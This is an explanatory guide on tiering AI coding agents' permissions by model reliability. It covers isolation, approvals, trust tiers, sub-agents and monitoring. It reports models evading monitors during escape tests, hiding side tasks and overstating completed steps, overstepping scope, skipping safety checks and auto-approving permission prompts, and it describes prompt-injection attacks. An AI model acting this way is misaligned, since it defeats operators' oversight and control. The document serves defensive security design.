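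Seeded tests put a harmless trap into real work, such as a decoy credential beside a real bug or a planted instruction in a realistic report. The model should find them harder to recognize than a separate benchmark. The company can also choose how many to plant, so it doesn't have to wait for rare events. But planted cases may not resemble natural ones. Anthropic says Apollo's artificial attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

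The trap must also be harmless if the agent falls for it. AISI stopped running its cyber tests with open internet access as standard after the July incident.

The company can also use the agent's track record at the access level just below the one it is considering. This works best if each level adds only one kind of action. If an agent has edited single records in the test database, and then single production records that the company can restore, it has already faced many of the problems it would meet with broader write access. It would have faced hardly any of them if it had gone straight from reading to full control.

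Monitoring real work shows everyday behavior better, but a log without alerts is weaker evidence when the model is good at avoiding the monitor. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested a monitor that checked only the agent's actions, in a simulated sandbox with the weakest protection. Of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI tested it without its usual safeguards, so the 45% is not a rate for normal use.

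Time constrains all of these methods. If the coding agent handles 20 bug reports a day, 300 clean runs take three working weeks, but 3,000 take about seven months. Fable 5 was current in July 2026, and Fable 5.2 was out by early November. By the time the company had enough runs to support 0.1%, it would probably be using a different model.

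## Deciding which limits should depend on the model

The software company's coding agent now works under isolation, capability tokens and approval rules. The company could set any of these differently for the expensive model and the cheap one. The three limits differ in how reliable they are when a model goes wrong and how much work it takes to maintain several versions of each.

| | Isolation | Capability tokens | Approval rules |
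|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Which files, programs and addresses the agent can reach | Which action on which resource, for how long and how often | Whether an action fits what the user asked for |
| Whether a misled model can get it changed | Not in a sealed VM; sometimes in a process sandbox that allows exceptions | No, but it can misuse any argument the policy leaves open | Yes, by persuading the user or the reviewer model |
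| How it fails | A flaw in the barrier, or a permitted address that allows too much | A rule that is too broad, or a field that nobody labeled | A tired user approves, or the reviewer model misses the problem, as it did with about 17% of overeager actions |
| What it costs | Setup, upkeep and some tools that stop working | Policy writing, under 0.2 milliseconds per check, and 2.0 to 7.2 points of completed tasks | Users' attention, or a second model that blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions |
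| How easily it varies by tier | With difficulty, since each tier needs its own environment | Easily, by changing a grant | Very easily, by changing a setting |

The figures for tokens come from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests of AgentCap, and those for the reviewer model from Anthropic.

The limits that are easiest to vary are also the easiest for a misled model to get around. Changing an approval rule takes one setting, but the rule relies on a person or a second model that the agent's request can mislead. A microVM is harder to vary, but an agent can't get out of it by writing a persuasive request. This is a practical reason to keep isolation the same for every model and vary mostly the approvals. People disagree, though, about whether access should depend on the model's quality at all.

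### The case for giving better models more access

The argument has four steps:

1. A better model causes harm less often.
2. Withholding access also has a cost, because people then do work that the agent could have done.
3. That cost grows as agents become able to do more valuable work.
4. Wider access is therefore worth granting once its benefit exceeds the expected harm.

Anthropic reasons this way about giving Claude access to internal services that it would once have refused. It says that this access makes its developers more productive, and that the loss from not deploying an agent becomes large once the agent can do the work of a person or a team. Security staff can easily overlook this loss because incident reports don't cover work that an agent could have done.

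There is good evidence that failures have become rare. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and those actions were attempts to finish the user's task. At just under that rate, an organization that generates a million responses a month would still see nearly a hundred with unwanted actions.

But "better" has to mean better at avoiding the failure in question. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether models stay within the permissions of a skill, which is a set of written instructions for one kind of job. In one of its tasks, the model receives the whole document, with the limits stated in plain language, yet models didn't always treat those limits as binding. When *FORTIS* compared smaller and larger models from the same family, no step up in size improved the results in every setting, and one step made all of them worse.

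Training may improve a model in ways that size does not. Pogorelec's figures, for instance, show a more than tenfold drop in the use of outside credentials or files between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The first step of the argument therefore holds for a model that someone has measured on the relevant failure, but not for one that is merely bigger or newer.

Anthropic makes this argument from experience, but it doesn't think reliability alone justifies giving a model more access. It adds the condition that the products "can be made safe", and it treats limiting the damage an agent can do (its blast radius) as the main engineering problem.

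### What wider access costs

Suppose a model makes one harmful error in 1,000 actions, and the company's limits cap the damage from any error at $1,000. The expected cost per action is at most

1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1

The company then switches to a model that is ten times as reliable, and rewards it with access under which an error could cost $100,000:

1/10,000 × $100,000 = $10

The expected damage from the better model is now ten times as high. Under the old cap, it would have been 10 cents. To keep it at $1, the company could raise the cap only in proportion to the drop in the error rate, which here means to $10,000.

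The wider access may still be worth having. If it saves $30 of a developer's time per action and the narrower access saves $5, the company's net gain per action is $20 with the wider access and $4.90 with the narrower. On average, then, the wider access is worth more.

However, the average depends on an error rate that is hard to establish. The company would need roughly 30,000 independent actions without an error to support a rate of one in 10,000, while a cap on damage works as soon as the company sets it. If the new model turned out to be only twice as reliable as the old one, the wide access would cost $50 per action on average, and the company would lose $20 per action instead of gaining $20.

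An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one $100,000 error is about 10%. A company with $60,000 in reserve might not survive such an error, even if the average is favorable.

Running many agents makes this worse, because they can all act on the same signal. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner who tolerated $250,000 of total exposure per day. When a price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once, every order stayed within the $50,000 limit, but the total was on average 2.4 times what the owner tolerated. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times.

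Mohammadi's remedy is a budget that all the agents share. It charges each order for a near-worst-case loss of 52% of the order's value, although the average loss in the simulation was 25%. The budget kept every run within the tolerance, but let through only 14% of the orders in the rush. It also depends on someone estimating the losses correctly, including the chance that many happen together.

More reliable agents wouldn't have solved this problem, because each agent was already buying for a sensible reason. A company's finances determine how much it can afford to lose, so its limit on total loss should stay the same whichever model it uses.

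### What the phishing test shows

In Anthropic's phishing test of February 2026, an employee pasted in a malicious prompt that a researcher had sent, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. Greater trust in the model wouldn't address this failure. The instruction came from the user, so using a model that scored higher on ignoring strangers' text wouldn't have helped.

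Suppose a later model followed the prompt a tenth as often, in 9.6% of runs. If the attacker got ten employees to paste it, the chance of at least one success would still be about 64%. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped all 25 runs with either model.

When the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked the prompt up. An agent could now receive the same text from an employee or in a message it happened to read, and a resistance score for one route wouldn't cover the other.

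### The case for trusting no model

The opposite view is that a company should design its limits as if the model were hostile, regardless of the model's test scores. On this view, nobody can guarantee what a model will do, since unusual input or bad luck may lead it to propose anything. Limits should therefore be enforced outside the model, where they hold however it behaves, because a limit that relies on the model's good behavior fails just when the company needs it.

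AgentCap's threat model takes this approach. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker may control what the agent reads and may choose the calls that the model proposes. They instead trust the policy engine, the gateway and the signing keys. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that the model is like a program running on an operating system, whose kernel has to handle any request safely, even from a hostile process. The paper calls for a security argument that works for any model, and treats a robust model as a way to reduce how much the other defenses have to handle.

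Microsoft came to a similar view after four failures of its cloud-services agent, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The image was only a test, but it could have contained a customer's data. Microsoft now blocks the agent's outgoing connections by default, so such an upload would fail even if the agent attempted it.

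The best reply is that treating the model as untrusted helps a company build a boundary, but helps much less with bad decisions inside it. Another of Microsoft's failures is an example. An agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent went ahead anyway, relying on its memory of a similar case in which shutting down had been safe. It had the authority to shut machines down, and it used the normal route.

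Microsoft currently has a person approve every change and blocks deletions entirely. It calls this approach safe but crude, because all changes are treated alike. It is building a guard that would evaluate each action by what it does, what it affects and how current the evidence for it is. Microsoft concedes that a smarter model would let more actions run without a person, but insists that the controls should determine which ones.

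The boundary can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before many commands that could send data out but let one common network command run without it. Instructions hidden in a file could get the agent to use that command to leak secrets. When a policy has a gap, the outcome depends on the model's behavior, as AgentCap's tests on two models showed.

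The comparison with an operating system also supports the more moderate conclusion that a company can assume the model will fail when it builds its boundary and still choose the model carefully. A kernel treats every program as potentially hostile, yet administrators are still careful about which programs they install.

### The case for limiting abler models more tightly

Some people would give the most capable models the fewest permissions, the reverse of the usual order. Every list of forbidden actions is incomplete, and a more capable model is more likely to find the actions it leaves out and can do more damage with them. People also watch such a model less closely because it usually works well.

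In its system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as the best-aligned it had released, but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

The model had scored as safer than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on tests that measured only its inclinations. The worst incidents in Anthropic's internal use all involved earlier versions of the model, and they resulted from what it could do and where staff were using it. In one case, a researcher asked it to stop a single job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky those versions were when it first deployed them internally.

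OpenAI has started to tie some of its controls to how capable a model is. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the company's new rules in response to a break-in by its models that July. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. For Astra-class models, this monitoring covers all research work with tools. The rules apply to every model above the threshold, even one with a clean record.

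The best reply is that a model more able to do harm isn't necessarily more inclined to do it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent, more capable Claude models misbehave far less often in deliberately weak sandboxes than earlier ones. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public product's harness and instructions.

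Good barriers also still work. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes OpenAI's incident to gaps in how the company had applied known security principles, and doesn't treat it as evidence that containment is hopeless.

Neither point is a reason to be less careful, because real sandboxes often have flaws. During a partner's testing, Mythos 5.1 used one such flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

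"Tighter" limits can mean fewer permissions or a stronger barrier, and the argument about unforeseen routes supports a stronger barrier. Removing the coding agent's access to order lookup, for example, would not protect against a flaw in the microVM. Operators can reduce that risk by blocking everything by default, running fewer services that the agent can reach, and monitoring for unexpected behavior. A more capable model can still keep the tools its job requires.

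The software company could build its barrier for the most capable model it expects to use, and run the cheap model behind the same barrier. The microVM costs no more, and the company won't have to rebuild it at the next upgrade. It still needs to check that its reviewer model can adequately review a more capable agent. When auto mode came out, Willison noted that its reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if a different model ran the agent, so upgrading the agent didn't necessarily improve the review.

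### Sorting the limits

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system with both flexible and fixed limits. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more by drawing on a budget. A fixed ceiling rules out certain combinations of access, however much of the budget remains.

Borrowing becomes more expensive as the agent gets closer to the ceiling. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains, the system multiplies the price by

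1/(1 − φ)

The multiplier follows Meta's Rule of Two, which allows a session to have at most two of three risky properties. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses.

In a simulated attack, a planted instruction led the agent to borrow read access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out. The ceiling blocked both of its attempts to open a channel for publishing what it had read. The agent had lost access to the repositories by the second attempt, but what it had already read still counted toward the ceiling. The simulation used chosen numbers and didn't test a real model, but it shows why a budget isn't enough. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a leak can take seconds, so access whose misuse can't be undone should fall under the ceiling or require approval each time.

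A company can sort its own limits in much the same way, by asking these questions about each one in order:

1. Does the job ever need the access that this limit blocks? If not, keep the limit for every model.
2. Do other limits depend on this one? If so, keep it the same for every model, and make it strong enough for the ablest.
3. If the agent used the access as badly as possible, could the company undo the damage or afford it? If not, withhold the access or have a person approve each use, whatever the model.
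4. Would a better model make the failure rarer, and has the company measured this model on it? If both answers are yes, the limit can vary. Otherwise, use the strictest setting.

For the coding agent, the answers are as follows:

| Limit | Fixed or variable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No cloud credentials and no publishing token | Fixed | Fixing bugs never requires them |
| The microVM and its proxies | Fixed | Every other limit depends on them |
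| A developer reads each change before merging it | Fixed | A bad release reaches every customer |
| A person approves any search of the whole orders table | Fixed | The company couldn't recall leaked records |
| Number of order lookups per bug report | Variable | Each lookup returns one order, without a name or address |
| Who approves a lookup of another customer's order | Variable | A wrong decision exposes one order |
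| How many bug reports the agent works through before someone checks on it | Variable | Its edits stay on its own branch |

The order lookups are a borderline case. Like a leaked table, a leaked order can't be recalled, so a strict reading of Parkinson and colleagues would require approval for each lookup. The company could reasonably accept the leak of a few orders without names, but it should set a maximum number of lookups that applies to every model. Within that maximum, the cheap model might get two lookups per report and the expensive model five. A developer could approve the cheap model's requests for other customers' orders, while a reviewer model handles the expensive model's requests.

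Before relying on a fixed limit, the company should find out whether the agent can get the same result another way. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through a route that skipped the check.

The developer's review is the fixed limit that people are most likely to want to remove. If the expensive model's changes are nearly always good, reading each one will start to feel like a waste of time, and someone will suggest merging them automatically. The model's record may justify letting it work through more bug reports between checks, but a bad release would still reach just as many customers.

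## Assigning models to trust tiers

The software company can assign each model to a trust tier and have the harness look up the permissions, rather than set each variable limit separately for every model it tests. This makes little difference with two models and three variable limits, but it matters more when the company adds models or when an untested model appears in the middle of a job.

### Tiers in current products and laboratories

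Claude Code already limits auto mode to certain models. According to Anthropic's documentation, older models, including Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and the Claude 3 models, cannot use it on any provider. On Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, only the Fable models, Haiku 5.5, Opus 4.7 and later, and Sonnet 5 and later can use it. Sessions with any other model on those three platforms start in Manual mode.

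The list comes without a reason, so the cutoff may reflect compatibility rather than trust. If it reflects trust, the fallback is a little odd, because in Anthropic's own experiment the reviewer model caught far more dangerous commands than people answering prompts did. A developer on an older model may therefore get both a weaker model and a weaker check. The fallback is stricter in scripted runs, where nobody is there to answer a prompt. Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or the company's own software allows it. A lower tier should work more like that, by reducing what the agent can do instead of only changing who approves its actions.

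Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a restricted tier that applied to the model's first usable version for 24 hours. Anthropic kept that version out of internal agent tools and let only a small group try it, because the model's abilities had jumped so far. Normally, staff could use a new version in their agents as soon as its tests during training looked good enough.

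During that day, specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents and watched what the model did. They ran automated audits, including one that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming. Security staff tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

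The reviewers found no sign of a coherent hidden goal, and the model refused to steal anything even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. The reviewers recommended going ahead, and staff got access on February 24.

The review missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only in later, monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons. Its automated auditor has trouble imitating very long sessions, and rare behavior takes many transcripts to find. A small test group uses a model in fewer ways than a whole company does, and reviewers with one day to work focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it. That seems right for a check that only had to catch disasters, but passing it isn't enough to justify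 giving a model long unsupervised sessions.

Even after the review, Anthropic kept a fixed limit on Mythos Preview's permissions, although it considered the model its best aligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company used the model extensively as an autonomous agent but gave it no permission to manage access controls.

OpenAI's rules after its July break-in also sort models into levels, but by ability, and OpenAI uses the levels to set how closely it monitors each model. Microsoft offers a toolkit that scores whole agents. In that toolkit, a parent agent's trust caps the trust of the agents below it, according to *KYA* (Quadri, 2026).

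### What carries the trust level

Proposals differ on what a trust level should be attached to. This choice determines what happens to the level when the company changes its model.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns a trust level to each skill, so one agent can have a different level for each kind of job. At the "shadow" level, the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions, and at "full", people only audit the records afterwards. A sales agent might have full autonomy when judging whether a customer is worth pursuing, but only be allowed to draft contract terms. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval at every level.

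The design fits the way people delegate to one another. The agent can't edit its own level, and ordinary code outside the model checks the level when an action runs. But the check covers only whether the skill may act, not what the action contains, and nothing yet limits what the agent can read. An agent limited to drafts could still read every customer file in the shared repository. A skill also keeps its level when someone replaces the model, unless a person remembers to lower it. Larsen and Moghaddam present the design as a position for debate and haven't tested it.

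*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on skills that a company downloads from strangers. In the lowest of its four tiers, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In the second it can read the instructions, in the third it can act under supervision, and in the fourth it can act alone within preset limits. Unvetted skills start in the lowest tier.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the second of these tiers is weaker than it looks. Once a model has read a package's instructions, it may follow them with whatever tools it already has, so reading is safe only if the harness blocks tool calls in the meantime.

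Their case study is ClawHavoc, a campaign that put 1,184 malicious skills into the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Some stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and 91% included prompt injections. A more trustworthy model might have resisted some of those injections, but it would not have made the programs in the packages safer to run. Package tiers are therefore worth having alongside model tiers.

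Quadri's system, KYA, scores the whole agent from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more risk. It adds points for such things as write access, sensitive data and the lack of human oversight, then multiplies the total if it finds a dangerous combination:

score = min(100, sum of points × min(2, product of multipliers))

For example, one agent that ran code based on users' input had 63 points. Combining code execution with user input multiplies the score by 1.5, so its final score was 94. Scores below 30 count as low risk, 30 to 59 as medium, 60 to 84 as high, and 85 or more as critical. By default, a critical agent needs explicit approval.

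In KYA, the model itself contributes at most 10 points, compared with 30 for running without human oversight. An enterprise model gets 0 points, a frontier model 3, an open model 8 and one the company hosts itself 10. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably both get 3, although Mythos 5 was far more likely to use outside credentials or files. KYA rightly gives most of the weight to access, but scoring models by where they come from is a poor way to tell two of them apart. Quadri based the weights on governance literature, attack tests and expert judgment, and doesn't claim they are optimal.

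Reputation is the most ambitious basis for assigning trust tiers. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) imagine agents hiring other agents they have never worked with. They distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which depends on who is delegating and what the task is, so an agent with an excellent record may still not meet a hospital's requirements. Less trusted agents would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with strong reputations would work with less supervision.

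An agent can game a public score by accepting only easy work. Jiang and colleagues report that faked downloads helped push a skill with nine vulnerabilities to the top of the rankings on OpenClaw's marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues prefer signed credentials, each for one kind of work, to a single score. These are harder to fake, but their reliability depends on who signs them.

| What carries the level | Proposal | What happens when the model changes | Main gap |
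|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Larsen and Moghaddam | The level stays until someone lowers it | It doesn't limit reading |
| Package | Jiang and colleagues | Nothing, since the level concerns the package | A safe package can still be misused |
| Whole agent | Quadri | KYA flags the change, and the score may move by up to 10 points before multiplying | It goes by the model's origin, not its test results |
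| Credentials and reputation | Tomašev and colleagues | It depends on what the credential covers | Easy tasks and careless signers |

The record belongs to a combination of model, harness and job. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which well-made skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, and a smaller model with those skills could outperform a larger one without them. The software company has only one harness and one job, so it can assign the tier to an exact model version and test again if the harness or the job changes.

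### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman adds in its summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, that organizations should deploy agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks.

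Under a strict reading, the coding agent could fix bugs but not look up customers' orders. The company can argue that single orders without names or addresses aren't sensitive, but a search of the whole table would be much harder to defend.

The joint guidance also warns against checking permissions only once. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access at startup and keeps it after an attacker takes over one of its components. The attacker can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request. A harness that looks up a model's tier only at the start of a session has the same weakness.

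The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, in advice on using agents for cyber defense. It asks for explicit limits on what agents plan and carry out by themselves, and for a way to stop them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. That comes close to recommending tiers, but the company still has to decide how much assurance each tier needs.

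Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update that added examples on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automation too readily. For a tier table, accountability means at least that a named person signs each model's tier assignment.

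The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, authorize and audit what they do, and limit prompt injection. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. A gateway can't apply the right trust tier unless it can identify the agent making a call and the model it runs on.

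### Four tiers for the coding agent

The company's fixed limits, such as the microVM and a developer's review of every change before merging, apply in every tier. The tiers vary the rest:

| | Tier 1: test | Tier 2: supervised | Tier 3: routine | Tier 4: extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A throwaway copy of the repository, with packages installed | The agent's working copy | Same as tier 2 | Same as tier 2 |
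| Network | The model's provider | Also the package mirror and the agent's own branch | Same as tier 2 | Same as tier 2 |
| Tools | Read, edit, run commands, look up made-up orders | Read, edit, run commands | Also two real order lookups per bug report | Five real order lookups per bug report |
| Credentials | Decoys only | A proxy holds the GitHub token | A gateway also holds the database credential | Same as tier 3 |
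| Approvals | None, because nothing leaves the test | A developer checks the work after every bug report | A developer approves lookups of other customers' orders and checks after every 5 reports | A reviewer model approves those lookups; a developer checks after every 20 reports |
| Required evidence | The exact version, and a provider cleared to receive the source code | Failure rate below 5% on every test | Below 2% on every test, including 5-report sessions | Below 1% on every test, including 20-report sessions |

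File and network access barely changes after tier 2, because the company decided not to vary isolation. The upper tiers differ mostly in how many orders the agent can see and how long it works before a person checks its work.

The percentages are 95% upper limits on the failure rate, not the rates the company observed. The company chose them based on how much cleanup its developers could do. At 20 bug reports a day, a 5% rate of wrong edits means about one a day, a 2% rate about two a week, and a 1% rate about one a week. Another company could reasonably choose other numbers, but it should do so before seeing any model's results.

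The upper tiers also require testing in long sessions, because Anthropic's one-day review did not test those enough. A model that behaves well on single bug reports may behave differently on the fifteenth in a row, after hours of working around the same obstacle.

Now suppose the company tests the expensive model, the cheap model, and a new model that is better at programming than either. Each model is tested on 500 different cases in each of four tests. The table gives the number of failures, followed by the upper limit that the result supports. The longer sessions gave similar results.

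| Test | Expensive model | Cheap model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the wrong file, branch or record | 0 (0.6%) | 4 (1.8%) | 0 (0.6%) |
| Obeyed a planted instruction | 1 (0.9%) | 4 (1.8%) | 0 (0.6%) |
| Went outside its stated limits | 0 (0.6%) | 3 (1.5%) | 14 (4.3%) |
| Chose a broader tool too early | 1 (0.9%) | 4 (1.8%) | 0 (0.6%) |
| Average observed failure rate | 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.7% |
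| Tier | 4 | 3 | 2 |

These tests give little evidence about whether a model is hiding a goal of its own, so the company relies on the fixed limits and monitoring in every tier to guard against this.

### Why the weakest result sets the tier

On average, the new model fails slightly less often than the cheap one. If the company pooled the four tests, both models would have an upper limit of just over 1% and go into tier 3. But the new model's failures are all of one kind. If every real bug report were as likely to trigger that failure as the test cases were, the new model would have about a 13% chance of going outside its limits at least once in the five reports between checks, compared with about 3% for the cheap model.

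The average hides this because it lets success on one test offset failure on another. When an agent is in use, resisting strangers' instructions doesn't make up for searching for someone else's credentials. The average also depends on which tests the company included. Adding two tests that the new model passes easily would improve the average without improving the model's behavior.

Mythos Preview shows the same problem in a real model, because an average of its behavior would understate how much caution it requires. According to Anthropic's system card, it rarely took reckless or destructive actions, but when it did, the consequences tended to be worse than with less capable models. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It urged outside partners not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard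 to reverse.

Using the weakest result will sometimes put a good model in too low a tier. To reach tier 4 with 500 cases per test, a model can fail at most once on each of the four tests. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 on every test still has about a 31% chance of failing more than once on at least one of them. More cases would reduce that chance. If a model is placed too low, developers check the agent's work more often than necessary, which is easier to correct than a leak.

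The company can also make an exception when a weakness matters only for some jobs. If a model's only poor result was on planted instructions, it could work in a higher tier on bug reports written by the company's own developers, as long as nothing else it read came from strangers. The new model doesn't qualify, because an agent can go outside its limits on any bug report, whoever wrote it. Each exception needs its own settings and tests, so a small company should allow very few.

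### Models nobody has tested

An untested model belongs in tier 1, whatever its price or leaderboard rank. If the company has run only three of the four tests, the missing one counts as a failure. The developer's published results can help the company decide which models to test, but they come from a different harness. Two research teams got very different rates of over-privileged tool selection for the same small Llama model.

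Jiang and colleagues also start unvetted packages at the bottom. KYA starts every new agent higher, with a trust score of 50 out of 100, which counts as "neutral". This score is separate from the risk score and falls when an agent misbehaves. Starting at 50 treats a lack of evidence as moderately good evidence, though it may be convenient for a company with hundreds of agents to register.

The company should know who runs an unknown model before assigning it even to tier 1. Every file the agent reads goes to the model's provider, so testing the model on the real repository means sending that provider the source code. If the company wouldn't give the provider its code under any other arrangement, the model gets no tier.

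Unknown models in tier 1, the lowest tier, have no real credentials, but they still need the strongest barrier because one of them may be the most capable model the company has ever run. Tier 1 therefore uses the same microVM as tier 4 rather than whatever container is handy.

When another company supplies an agent, it may not disclose which model the agent uses and may change the model at any time. The software company also can't run the agent in its own test environment. It should treat anything the agent sends as untrusted text and give the agent no access of its own.

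### Sub-agents on weaker models

To save money, an agent on the expensive model might hand simple work to a helper on the cheap one. The helper should get only what both its own tier and the agent that called it allow:

helper's access = what the caller grants ∩ what the helper's tier permits

For example, the lead agent is in tier 4 and may look up five orders for a bug report. Its helper is in tier 3, so it can make at most two of those lookups, and they count toward the lead agent's five. If an agent on the cheap model calls a helper on the expensive one, the helper can't use tier 4 permissions for that call. Otherwise the cheap model could get around its own limits by having a more trusted model act for it, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler.

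When an agent delegates part of a job, Tomašev and colleagues likewise want it to pass on only the access that part requires. They add that an agent may be fit to use a permission but not to judge who else should have it. Some agents should therefore need an outside check before they delegate at all.

The harness has to enforce this because agents don't reliably do it themselves. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview occasionally started sub-agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended, in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, after the harness blocked an earlier version of the model from starting an agent that skipped permission checks, the model started one with normal permissions and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever a prompt appeared. Claude Code now ignores any permission mode in a sub-agent's own settings while auto mode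 is on. Its reviewer model checks the task before the sub-agent starts, then each action that needs review, and then the final report.

That last check matters because a helper with no permissions can still do harm by being wrong. If it wrongly reports that nothing uses a file, the lead agent may delete that file. In auto mode, a report that the reviewer model flags still reaches the lead agent, with a warning attached. Some models cope with bad reports better than others. Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview kept questioning its sub-agents until it had good reason to be confident, but the company shouldn't count on that. The lead agent should check a helper's finding itself before acting on it in a way the helper's tier wouldn't allow.

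KYA instead raises the lead agent's risk score when it delegates to risky helpers. In Quadri's example, an agent that sorts loan applications has no administrator tools, but it gets 8 extra points for relying on a high-risk helper that reviews them, which brings its score to 61, just inside the high band. People can use the penalty to decide where to look, but it doesn't restrict what the helper can do, so it can't replace a limit on the helper's access.

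### When the model changes by itself

Some systems switch models automatically. A harness may fall back to another model when the usual one is unavailable, or a router may send easy requests to a cheaper model. A model name such as "latest" may also start pointing to a new version.

The gateway should therefore look up the tier for every call, using the exact model version that proposed the call. If a session switches from the expensive model to the cheap one, the lower tier applies from the next call. The lower tier should stay in force until the session ends, even if the session switches back, because the context now contains the cheap model's conclusions and possibly instructions that the expensive model would have recognized as planted.

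If the router doesn't report which model it chose, the company should use the lowest tier of any model the router might choose. Averaging the tiers by how often each model runs assumes that the router chooses at random, which routers don't do. An attacker might write a bug report that looks easy so that the router sends it to the cheap model.

This rule is hardest to follow during an outage. If the only substitute is untested, the agent should stop working on real bug reports until a tested model is available. The company can accept a few hours' delay in fixing bugs and use the time to run the substitute through tier 1.

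The reviewer model can change too. When Claude Code makes the review requests itself, it normally uses Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, the agent's own model takes over the review, or an Opus model does in a Fable session. The reviewer may then be prone to the same mistakes as the agent. Since tier 4 replaces a developer's approval with a reviewer model's, an agent should stay in that tier only while the reviewer is the one the company tested. If another model takes over, the agent drops to tier 3.

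KYA can detect some of these changes. It computes a fingerprint from 18 settings, including the choice of model, and reports any difference from the approved version. It can't detect when a provider changes a model's behavior without changing its name. Asking the provider for a fixed, dated version reduces that risk, but the company still has to trust the provider not to change that version.

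## Raising, lowering and resetting trust

The test results that put a model in a tier go out of date because the coding agent's model, its tools and the attacks against it keep changing. The agent's daily work also produces new evidence. The company needs rules for moving a model up or down and for deciding when its old results no longer count.

### Why most schemes promote slowly and demote at once

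Most published schemes make access much harder to gain than to lose. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-lived personal assistants, an agent earns promotion over several review cycles, but one verified incident demotes it automatically. Jiang and colleagues would let a skill act alone only after it has behaved reliably many times, and would revoke that permission after a single safety violation.

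One reason is that demoting a model too late can cost far more than promoting it too late. Another is that a failure carries more information than a success. Suppose a model is either good, failing in 0.1% of jobs, or bad, failing in 2%. A failure is 20 times as likely from the bad model, while a clean job is only about 1.02 times as likely from the good one (0.999/0.98). The number of clean jobs that offsets one failure is therefore

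ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.98) ≈ 156

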